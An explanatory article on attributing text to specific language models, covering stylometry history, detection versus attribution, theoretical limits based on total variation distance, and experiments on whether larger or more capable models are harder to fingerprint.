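# Whether more capable language models become harder to attribute and fingerprint

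## What does it mean to attribute text to a language model?

Attributing text to a language model means working out which model, or which developer's family of models, produced it. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Models from different developers write in slightly but measurably different ways, such as how often they use a particular word, how they open an answer, and how readily they use headings and lists. An investigator compares these features in a text of unknown origin with samples from known models. This can help trace the source of a disinformation campaign, for example, or check that a paid service runs the model it advertises. Researchers disagree about whether attribution gets harder as models become more capable, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use the same words for different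 things.

### From the Federalist Papers to machine text

Stylometry, the identification of an author from measurable habits of writing, is much older than language models. Its classic case is the Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians long disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, concluded from word counts that Madison wrote all twelve.

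Hamilton's and Madison's styles are hard to tell apart. Their sentences average 34.55 and 34.59 words. Topical words don't help either, since anyone writing about armies will use "war" a lot. The words that distinguish them are articles, prepositions and conjunctions, whose rates hardly change with the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison used it about once in six thousand.

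Suppose a disputed essay runs to 2,000 words and never uses "upon". At Hamilton's rate we would expect six occurrences, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, of seeing none. At Madison's rate we would expect a third of an occurrence, and the probability of none is about 0.72. The word's absence is therefore roughly 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay. We multiply our prior odds by this ratio, and also by the ratios for other words, provided the words vary independently. Mosteller and Wallace combined thirty words in this way and got odds that often ran into the millions, though for the weakest case, No. 55, the odds were only 80 to 1. They did not take the largest odds at face value, because Madison might have heavily revised Hamilton's drafts, or someone might have made an arithmetic error, and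 no formula for word counts covers such possibilities.

Once programs could write passable prose, researchers applied authorship attribution methods to it. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) divided the problem into three questions: whether two texts come from the same source, whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and which of several candidate models wrote it. For a large public test called *TURINGBENCH*, Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 news articles and gave each headline to 19 text generators, so each text had 20 possible authors, counting the journalists as one. Their best classifier identified the right author 81.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. People asked to spot the machine-written articles did little better than chance.

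### Detection, attribution, fingerprints, watermarks

Detection is the narrower question of whether a machine or a person wrote a text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) observes that most research addresses detection, and argues that even what counts as machine-generated text is unclear. Common definitions are broad enough to include a translation or a light polish of someone's own draft. Attribution has the same problem. If one model drafts a text, another rewrites it and a person edits the result, no single attribution is correct.

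A method can also succeed at detection or attribution without succeeding at the other. Detection requires distinguishing models' text from people's, while attribution requires distinguishing between models, so a pattern that all models share helps only with detection.

A fingerprint is a measurable, unintended pattern in a model's behaviour that distinguishes the model from others. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a developer deliberately adds to a model's output, for example to trace it later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*. An investigator matches a fingerprint against reference samples, which gives only a probable answer. Someone who holds the secret key can check for a watermark with more certainty. Much of the literature uses the two terms less consistently. For example, some developers train a model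 to give a secret response to a secret trigger. This is a watermark by the definitions above, but Liu and colleagues note that one paper calls it "instructional fingerprinting" and another "backdoor watermarking".

### How precisely can one name the source?

An investigator attributing text to a language model might name the model's developer, family, version or size. A family is one developer's line of models, such as GPT or Claude, and a version is one release within it. Some developers have more than one family, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. Many versions come in several sizes, which developers state as the number of parameters, the values set during training.

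Each step down this list tends to be harder than the one before, partly because anyone who names the right version has also named the right family and developer. The same guesses can therefore never score worse at a coarser level. The other reason is that models within a family usually share training data and methods. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that they resemble one another as a result, and that Meta's LLaMA models have a particularly uniform fingerprint across sizes. A developer normally changes something in the training from one version to the next, but models of the same version may differ in little except size.

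Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured the last two steps on Llama. Their classifier distinguished the 70-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 with 66.4% accuracy, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models of Llama 3.1 with 61.4% accuracy. Guessing gives 50% in both cases. The order is only a tendency, since a big jump in size can be easier to detect than a minor update.

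For practical reasons, many researchers try to identify only the family of models a text came from, not the specific model. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test of attribution for computer code, targets the family on the grounds that there are now too many deployed models to identify each one.

### What the investigator has to work with

Sometimes an investigator has only a text, such as an essay, a product review or a phishing email. At other times the investigator can question the system and study its answers. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call these passive and active fingerprinting. They add a "blind" setting for software agents, where a defender cannot read the agent's internal conversation and sees only what reaches the defender's own system: the requests the agent sends, including any text it writes in them, and the commands it runs there.

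Active evidence is usually stronger, because the investigator can pick questions on which models are known to differ. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using as few as eight well-chosen queries. With a found text, someone else chose the task, which may have left little room for the model's habits to appear. When Modarres and colleagues tested their eight-family classifier on prompts it had not trained on, it was right about 95% of the time on arguments and advice but only 36% on rewriting tasks, where the source text determines most of the content. In the tests in *Invisible Traces* (2025), passive observation and active questioning made up for each other's weaknesses.

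The terms "active" and "passive" have another meaning in the literature. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fingerprint "active" when a developer implants it and "passive" when a researcher discovers it, so the terms there describe where the pattern came from rather than who chose the questions.

Attribution also depends on whether the list of candidates is closed, meaning it is certain to include the true author, or open, meaning the author may be someone nobody thought to include. Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates, Hamilton and Madison, but still ran into trouble with No. 20, which the two men wrote jointly. Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed much of it from another writer, possibly Sir William Temple. A method that weighs only Hamilton against Madison will still produce odds for the borrowed sentences, but those odds are meaningless. Most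 studies of language models assume a closed list, but a text from the open internet might come from a model released last week or from a private modification that no researcher has sampled. A classifier with no option for "none of these" will assign it to a listed model anyway.

### Training and scoring a classifier

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used what is now the usual method. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a neural network on 10,000 responses per model to predict which model wrote each one, then tested it on the remaining 1,000 per model. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time.

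A classifier must be tested on texts held back from training, because it always scores better on the texts used to build it. Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted their words using half of the essays of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. In one of their analyses, the gap between Hamilton's and Madison's scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations on the first half to 4.5 on the second. When the texts come from language models, a held-out set like this still contains the same models, and usually the same kinds of writing, as the training set, so the test is in-distribution. Testing on models released after those used in training is a test under version shift, and a good score on one of these tests does not guarantee a good score on the other.

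A classifier's accuracy means little without knowing chance accuracy, the share of answers that guessing would get right. Chance accuracy is 20% with five equally common candidates and 50% with two. One way to compare different tests is to subtract chance accuracy from the classifier's accuracy and divide the result by one minus chance accuracy, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

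| Test | Candidates | Accuracy | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models (Sun and colleagues) | 5 | 97.1% | 20% | 96% |
| 19 generators and journalists (Uchendu and colleagues) | 20 | 81.7% | 5% | 81% |
| Eight families (Modarres and colleagues) | 8 | 81.4% | 12.5% | 79% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 4 | 59.8% | 25% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (Modarres and colleagues) | 2 | 66.4% | 50% | 33% |
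| Two sizes of Llama 3.1 (Modarres and colleagues) | 2 | 61.4% | 50% | 23% |

The 66.4% for two versions of Llama is a weaker result than the 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four. Even the last column allows only a rough comparison across studies, since Sun and colleagues trained on more than ten times as many texts per model as Modarres and colleagues did.

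Detection studies more often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector scores each text for how machine-like it looks, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends on both the detector and the texts. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 on text from Claude and at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

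AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but anyone who acts on a score has to choose one. That choice determines the true positive rate, which is the share of machine texts the detector catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. More generally, the false positive rate is the share of cases without the property tested for that are flagged as having it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a stated ceiling on false positives. The ceiling matters in practice, since a detector mentioned by Geng and Poibeau flagged up to 8% of genuine scientific abstracts, which would be up to eighty in a batch of a thousand.

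### "More capable" and "harder to attribute"

Studies have to approximate a model's capability, or how good it is, using its number of parameters, its release date, or its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Newer models are often larger and score higher, but a small recent model can outscore a much larger old one, so a finding about size doesn't necessarily apply to release date or skill.

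Whether TuringBench's detection results show that more capable models are harder to detect depends on whether capability means size or release date. Uchendu and colleagues scored five detectors by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that balances how many machine texts a detector catches against how many of the texts it flags are machine-written. The generator with the lowest average, 0.49, was a Facebook model with 749 million parameters. GPT-3, more than 200 times larger, came next at 0.55. Across four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, the average stayed between 0.58 and 0.62. These scores give little support to the idea that larger models are harder to detect. They give some support to the idea that newer ones are, because the Facebook model and GPT-3 were the two newest on the list, and Uchendu and colleagues read the result as a trend towards more human-like text. But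 two models are weak evidence of a trend, and length may also have affected the Facebook model's score, since its articles were the shortest, at about 100 words on average, and the detection test cut every article in half.

"Harder to attribute" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the text contains less signal to distinguish its source, or that the signal is there but the classifier learned its patterns from other models. The same experiment seems to include a case of each. A ready-made detector built for GPT-2 had an F1 of only 0.38 on articles from a model called CTRL, while a classifier that Uchendu and colleagues trained on CTRL's own output scored 0.996. CTRL's text was therefore easy to recognise, but the older detector had learned the wrong patterns for it. On the Facebook model's articles, the ready-made detector scored 0.48 and the newly trained classifier 0.47. This suggests that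 those short articles held little signal, or at least little that a 2021 classifier could find.

A falling score looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to collect text from the new model, retrain, and test again.

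## What does theory predict as models write better?

Retraining a classifier helps only if the new model's texts still differ from other texts in ways the classifier can detect. According to a well-known argument from probability theory, these differences will shrink as models improve, until even the best possible detector must fail. The mathematics is sound and extends to attribution, but the premise that better models write more like people is disputed.

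### A ceiling on every detector

Human writing and a model's writing can each be treated as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all texts. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

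A detector with a fixed cut-off flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it cannot catch more than 1% plus TV of the machine texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, averaged this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 and obtained a ceiling for any detector:

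AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Accusations of plagiarism need a stricter standard, such as catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

All of this holds for any two distributions. The prediction that detection will get harder comes from a further assumption, which Sadasivan and colleagues state explicitly: more advanced models that imitate a body of human text will have a smaller TV distance from it. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty in Authorship* goes further. It describes convergence on human text as "the intended goal of LLM training" and concludes that detection can work only for a time.

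Sadasivan and colleagues offer little evidence for their assumption, because there are too many possible texts to measure TV directly. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or pieces of words) whose true distribution they knew, and the exact TV fell as the networks got larger. In the other, they sorted real tokens into five groups, replaced each token in GPT-2's output and in ordinary web text with its group, and compared how often each sequence of groups occurred. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text at every sequence length. But merging tokens into groups can only hide differences between distributions, so the distance between the real texts could be large even if the distance between the merged texts is small.

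### More text, more evidence

The ceiling applies to a single text, but Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that investigators often have many. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. The ceiling then depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of whole collections of human and AI texts. If the texts are independent, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, unless individual human and AI texts have exactly the same distribution.

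By their estimate, the number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV². A TV of 0.1 limits a detector to an AUROC of 0.595 on one text, but on the order of a hundred texts would be enough to detect well. A TV of 0.01 would take on the order of ten thousand. On this account, detectors need more texts as models improve, but detection never becomes impossible.

In one experiment, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it classified two texts from the same source together instead of a single text. If a detector's scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, doubling the evidence raises an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so some of the gain probably came from how the pairs were built and used in training.

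The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* supports this reply, calling the impossibility result pessimistic because it ignores both the number of texts and their length. But extra texts are not always available. A teacher, for example, may have only one essay to judge. Extra texts can also be less informative than the basic formula assumes. Posts from a single account tend to repeat the same topics and phrases, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that it takes more texts to provide the same evidence when the texts are dependent in this way.

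### From detection to attribution

Suppose that two models, P and Q, both approach the same distribution of human text, H. TV obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

TV(P,Q) ≤ TV(P,H) + TV(Q,H)

Two models that converge on H therefore also converge on each other. If P and Q are equally likely to have written a text, an investigator can name the right one at most (1 + TV(P,Q))/2 of the time. When each model is 0.1 from H, they are at most 0.2 apart, so the investigator is right at most 60% of the time. Adding more candidates lowers this limit. For k equally likely models at an average distance d from H, accuracy is at most 1/k + d, which is 30% for five models at a distance of 0.1.

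Attribution and detection need not get harder together, however. Two models might share mannerisms that make them easy to distinguish from people but hard to distinguish from each other. Or they might depart from human writing in opposite directions, as in the two-model example, where an investigator could be right at most 60% of the time when deciding between the models and at most 55% when deciding between one of them and a person.

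The same inequality also converts a measured accuracy into a minimum distance. The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on five chat models named the right one 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models' average distance from any single way of answering the same prompts, human or not, was therefore at least 0.77, so they had not converged. A low accuracy would not prove that models had converged, because a better classifier might find differences that a weak one missed.

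Attribution may also be easier for a practical reason. The best possible test compares the probabilities that the two sources give to the text, and Mosteller and Wallace approximated this test with word counts. Although nobody can calculate the probability that human writing in general gives to an essay, an investigator can calculate the probability that a model gives to it if the model's weights are public and the investigator can make a reasonable guess at the prompt.

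### How close is close enough?

TV is hard to estimate, but training provides a related quantity. Developers train a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, to minimise its cross-entropy loss on real text. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect predictor. The gap between the loss and the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, per token.

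KL adds up over the tokens of a text, and Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If a model is 0.0001 nats per token above the floor, the total KL over a 200-token text (roughly 150 words) is 0.02, so TV is at most 0.1. No detector can then have an AUROC above 0.595, and no method can tell two such models apart with more than 60% accuracy. If the gap is 0.01 nats per token, the KL is 2 and Pinsker's limit on TV is 1, which places no limit on detection or attribution.

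| Gap per token (nats) | Tokens | Total KL | TV at most | AUROC at most | Two-model accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 60% |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A hundred texts of 200 tokens have the same total KL as one text of 20,000, so with enough text even the tiny gap in the first row can in principle be detected. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* showed in 2020 that, for a fixed false positive rate and independent tokens, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses shrinks exponentially with the per-token gap multiplied by the number of tokens. Both sides of the later dispute follow from this result, since a lower loss makes detection harder and a longer text makes it easier.

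Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so the size of the gap is also unknown. But when a newer model has a lower loss on the same data, the older model's gap must be at least the difference between the two losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, another name for this loss, of OpenAI's base models as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures are in nats, GPT-3.5's gap was at least 0.08 nats per token, which is 800 times the gap in the first row of the table.

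Progress since then does not suggest that models are about to reach the floor. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If a model's successor improves on it by 0.156, the model cannot have been within 0.0001 of the floor. The test data are OpenAI's own code, though, so the figures give only a rough idea of the scale for prose. A large KL also means only that Pinsker's inequality cannot rule out detection. It doesn't guarantee a large TV, so detection may still fail.

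### Do more capable models approach human text?

Sadasivan and colleagues allow H, the distribution of human text, to represent the writing of one person or of a group, and the choice changes the result. If a model perfectly matched the distribution of everyone's pooled online writing, one text from it would be indistinguishable from a text by a randomly chosen person. But a teacher with a student's earlier essays could still notice that the text differed from the student's writing, because the student doesn't write like a randomly chosen person. A bot account using this model would also seem to have a new author for every post, which few human accounts do.

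Chakraborty and colleagues think human writing is too diverse for a model ever to match it exactly. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and model writing to narrow, partly because human writing is changing as people learn from models' output, but they don't expect it to close.

The triangle inequality argument assumes that both models approach the same H. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, a 2025 theoretical paper, defines the training target as the distribution that generated the training documents. Developers who collect different documents give their models different targets, so the models can remain different even if each one learns its own target perfectly.

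The same paper uses a weaker notion of closeness than TV, under which two distributions are indistinguishable if no test below a certain size can separate them by more than a small margin. This is closer to an investigator's situation, because two models may differ in ways that only an impossibly large computation would reveal. Even when the theoretical limit on accuracy is high, a usable classifier may not get near it.

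An even bigger problem for the premise is that developers put base models through post-training before releasing them as chatbots. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and behave in a chosen way. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. That stage rewards good answers, whether or not a person would have written them. A model can become much more capable this way without becoming more humanlike, and some experiments suggest that post-training makes a model's signature stronger.

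Much recent progress has come from this stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Mowshowitz cautions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, and the figures may not correct for this.

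Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a less extreme split in 19 open-weight reasoning models. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, so roughly half of the improvement did not require the base model to get closer to human text. As a limiting case, Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Such a model would also be easy to recognise from a long enough text.

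The convergence argument is therefore strongest for base models trained on similar documents. It gives little reason to expect that the chat models people use will become harder to attribute as they become more capable.

### Attributing a set of texts

*The "code" of Ethics* (2023) argues that there is no general way to test whether a suspected model wrote a single piece of code when the investigator has no list of alternatives. Making any test better at excluding one unknown source makes it worse at excluding another, so the paper instead studies lists of candidate models and sets of snippets.

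*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that as a model generates a longer text, the text's log-perplexity under that model must approach the average entropy of the model's token predictions. Only a vanishingly small share of grammatical texts meets this condition. A long text whose log-perplexity is clearly far from that average therefore probably did not come from the model, but a text that matches it might still have come from somewhere else.

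*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) introduces Anubis, a test that determines whether most of a set of code samples came from a target model, without training on the rival models. Anubis uses the probabilities that the target model gives to the programs. Comparing only how often each program occurs would not work, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows so many programs that most would appear once or never.

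The test first draws a fresh reference set from the target model. It then sorts the programs in both sets into buckets by their probability under that model, with each bucket covering a factor of two, such as 1/1,024 to 1/512. If the unknown set has many more programs than the reference set in the low-probability buckets, the unknown set probably came from a different source. But another model could fill the buckets in the same proportions with different programs, so Anubis also compares how often particular programs recur within each bucket. It accepts the target model as the source only if the sets match on both comparisons.

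Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on 164 short Python problems, with 2,000 answers per problem from each of three code models. They mixed answers from the target, either DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma, with answers from Stable Code in varying proportions. Anubis had to decide whether the target had written most of the answers to a problem or very few of them. Its AUROC was consistently above 0.9 when the thresholds for "most" and "very few" were at least 70 percentage points apart, such as 90% and 20%. It outperformed DetectGPT, an established detector that the researchers adapted to work on sets of answers, and was still at least 80% reliable with 1,000 answers.

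These are favourable conditions. An investigator could collect 1,000 answers to the same problem by questioning a service repeatedly, but usually could not do so for code found online. The investigator also needs the target model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. All three models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether more capable models would require larger sets.

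## Are larger models harder to recognise than smaller ones?

Parameter count is the easiest of the usual measures of capability to study separately, because developers often release several sizes of a model together. Researchers can then compare large and small models of the same age and family. Early experiments of this kind found that text from larger models was harder to detect. Later ones found that size makes little difference to attribution, which is compatible with the earlier result.

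### The early evidence

In *From Text to Source* (2023), Antoun, Sagot and Seddah studied about 50 models, mostly base models, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. They had each model continue various web documents from the first ten words, then trained a separate classifier to distinguish that model's continuations from human writing. Each classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a small neural network already trained on general text. They tested every classifier on text from all the other models.

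AUROC generally fell as the tested model got larger, and it fell most when the classifier was trained on a small model's text. Training on a large model's text improved detection of other large models but worsened detection of small ones.

Antoun and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to name the source of a text. With 44 possible labels, its F1 score was only 17.7%, though guessing would have scored about 2%. Most of its mistakes were between models of the same family, usually neighbouring sizes. It scored 37% when naming the family (12 labels) and 38% when placing each text in one of six size ranges, where it confused the largest models least often. Larger models were therefore harder to detect here but no harder to place by size. However, the top range contained only four models, so the classifier may simply have learned to recognise those four.

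The low score for naming the source may reflect the classifier's small training set, only 800 texts per model, rather than a lack of fingerprints in base models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained a similar classifier on text from six base models from different families, all with about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew from 1,000 texts per model to a million, reaching 85.0%, compared with 17% for guessing.

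### Which detectors work across sizes?

When a detector uses one language model to score text from another, the size of the scoring model matters too. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tried 23 models as detectors on the output of 15 generators. Their test measures how much more probability the detecting model assigns to a text than to slightly altered copies of it. The difference tends to be larger for machine text than for human text.

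Mireshghallah and colleagues found that smaller models were better at detecting machine-generated text. The 125-million-parameter version of Facebook's OPT had an AUROC of 0.81 on text from ChatGPT, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than guessing. A model tends to give high probabilities to text from models of its own size or larger, but not to text from smaller ones, so a small detector works on a wider range of generators. A poor detection score on a large model's text may therefore be due to the detector.

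Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a separate classifier on each of 13 generators. They then compared each classifier's accuracy on another generator's text with that of the classifier trained on that generator. On news articles from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the classifier trained on the 7-billion version was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on the 13-billion version. On articles from the 7-billion version, the classifier trained on the 13-billion version was 1.2 points less accurate than the one trained on the 7-billion version.

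This seems to contradict the finding that classifiers trained on small models struggle with large ones. But the larger model in each of these same-family pairs was only about twice the size of the smaller one, while Antoun and colleagues compared models hundreds of times apart in size. The studies also used different measures. The gap Pu and colleagues measured will be small even if every classifier, including the one trained on the large model, struggles with that model's text.

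In experiments by Pu and colleagues, leaving a whole family out of the training data could reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than leaving out only the family's largest member. A classifier trained on a mixture of all 13 generators was 88.2% accurate at separating GPT-4's news articles from human ones. When they removed GPT-4 and the larger LLaMA from the mixture, accuracy fell only to 84.6%. When they removed both GPT-3 and GPT-4, it fell to 42.7%, worse than guessing. GPT-4 isn't simply a larger GPT-3, as they acknowledge, so this is not a pure test of size. The effect was much weaker for LLaMA, where removing both sizes reduced accuracy on the larger one from 84.5% to 80.8%.

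### Telling sizes of the same model apart

Sun and colleagues separated four post-trained sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where chance is 25%. They also tested the sizes in pairs, where chance is 50%. Modarres and colleagues did the same for three sizes of the later Qwen3.

| Pair | Ratio of sizes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 2.0 | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B | 2.3 | 63.1% |
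| Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B | 2.3 | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 4.6 | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B and 72B | 5.1 | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 10.3 | 83.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 1.8 | 62.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B and 32B | 2.3 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 4.0 | 73.8% |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

The two largest Qwen2.5 models are among the easiest to tell apart, whereas they should be the hardest if models lost their distinguishing features as they grew. The 72B model is the most distinctive of the four, with an average accuracy of 84.6% across its three pairs, compared with 75.2% for the 14B model.

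The ratio of sizes doesn't explain the results either. The 14B and 32B models are the hardest pair to separate in Qwen2.5 but the easiest in Qwen3. Sun and colleagues used larger training sets, but that alone should not reverse the order of the pairs. It is more likely that Alibaba's training differed more between some models than between others. Modarres and colleagues also conclude that parameter count alone does not determine how hard a pair is to separate. In their tests, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 were harder to separate than any pair in the table, despite a nearly ninefold difference in size.

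To study size without these differences in training, Suzuki and colleagues trained their own base models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. A classifier trained on a million texts from each model correctly identified the source of a text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 46.1% for three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data. In this experiment, size left a detectable trace in the text, but it was not much stronger than the trace left by random variation in training.

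### Replacing a small model with a large one

An investigator who only wants to name the family needs to know whether a classifier trained on a family's small models will still recognise its large ones. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested this in *OpenTuringBench*. They gave about 41,000 HuffPost headlines to seven open models, each with 4 to 11 billion parameters, and asked for a news article on each headline. They then trained classifiers to assign an article to one of the seven models or to a human journalist. For the size test, they replaced the articles by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with articles by versions of about 70 billion parameters, without retraining the classifiers.

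Their own classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.997 to 0.995. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test with other methods. The accuracy of DeTeCtive, a classifier that groups texts by writing style, fell from 99.83% to 99.36%. Their own method, ATLAS, fell from 99.80% to 99.70%, and the method from Sun and colleagues fell from 89.90% to 86.56%.

These overall scores understate the effect because only two of the eight sources changed, and the new articles made up only about a quarter of the test. If all the extra errors were on those articles, accuracy on them fell by about 2 points for DeTeCtive and 13 points for the method from Sun and colleagues. The larger models were therefore noticeably harder for one of these classifiers to recognise, but hardly any harder for the best ones.

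One result in the original experiment conflicts with this. La Cava and Tagarelli reported that DeTeCtive's F1 score fell from 0.997 to 0.742, which would mean that it misattributed almost as many articles as they had replaced. But they also reported an average precision of 0.990, where precision is the share of attributions to each source that were correct. With eight sources of roughly equal size, precision cannot be that high if a quarter of the articles are misattributed. Ko and colleagues also found no such drop, so the 0.742 is probably an error.

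Changing how the models chose their words affected recognition much more than changing their size did. La Cava and Tagarelli generated the training articles at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model pick its most probable next word almost every time. When they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the test articles, their classifier's F1 score fell to 0.838. The near-perfect scores in the size test may therefore depend partly on the unusually regular text that a low temperature produces.

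An investigator can also attribute text without training a classifier. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) developed tests that compare a text's log-perplexity under a candidate model with the average entropy of that model's predictions, as the work of Mudireddy and colleagues does. The tests require access to the model's probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them. They tried the method on 300-token texts from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B, treating each model in turn as the suspect and the other three as the alternatives.

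The test never missed a text by Qwen 32B, the largest model, and wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to it. It did worst on Llama 3 8B, missing 14% of its news articles and 10% of its encyclopedia-style passages. Radvand and colleagues suggest that similarity within a family matters more than scale. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about scale because Qwen was the only large model and also had no relative among the candidates. Belonging to the same family does not always cause errors, since the test also missed no texts by Llama 2, which had a relative among the candidates.

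### Why the findings differ

Most of the models Antoun and colleagues studied were base models, and many of the families were trained on overlapping web text. The convergence argument is strongest under these conditions. It is weaker for the Qwen models in the pairwise tests and the models in OpenTuringBench because they had been post-trained.

Sun and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of four models of similar size from different families. Their classifier was 87.3% accurate on the base versions and 96.3% accurate on the post-trained ones. The difference was greatest for Llama and Qwen, which the classifier told apart with 81.7% accuracy as base models and 97.8% after post-training. The base and post-trained versions received different kinds of prompts, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

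The older result that larger models are harder to recognise is also about detection, while most of the later results are about attribution. One can get harder without the other. In the size-range test by Antoun and colleagues, the classifier made the fewest mistakes on the largest models, even though they were the hardest to detect.

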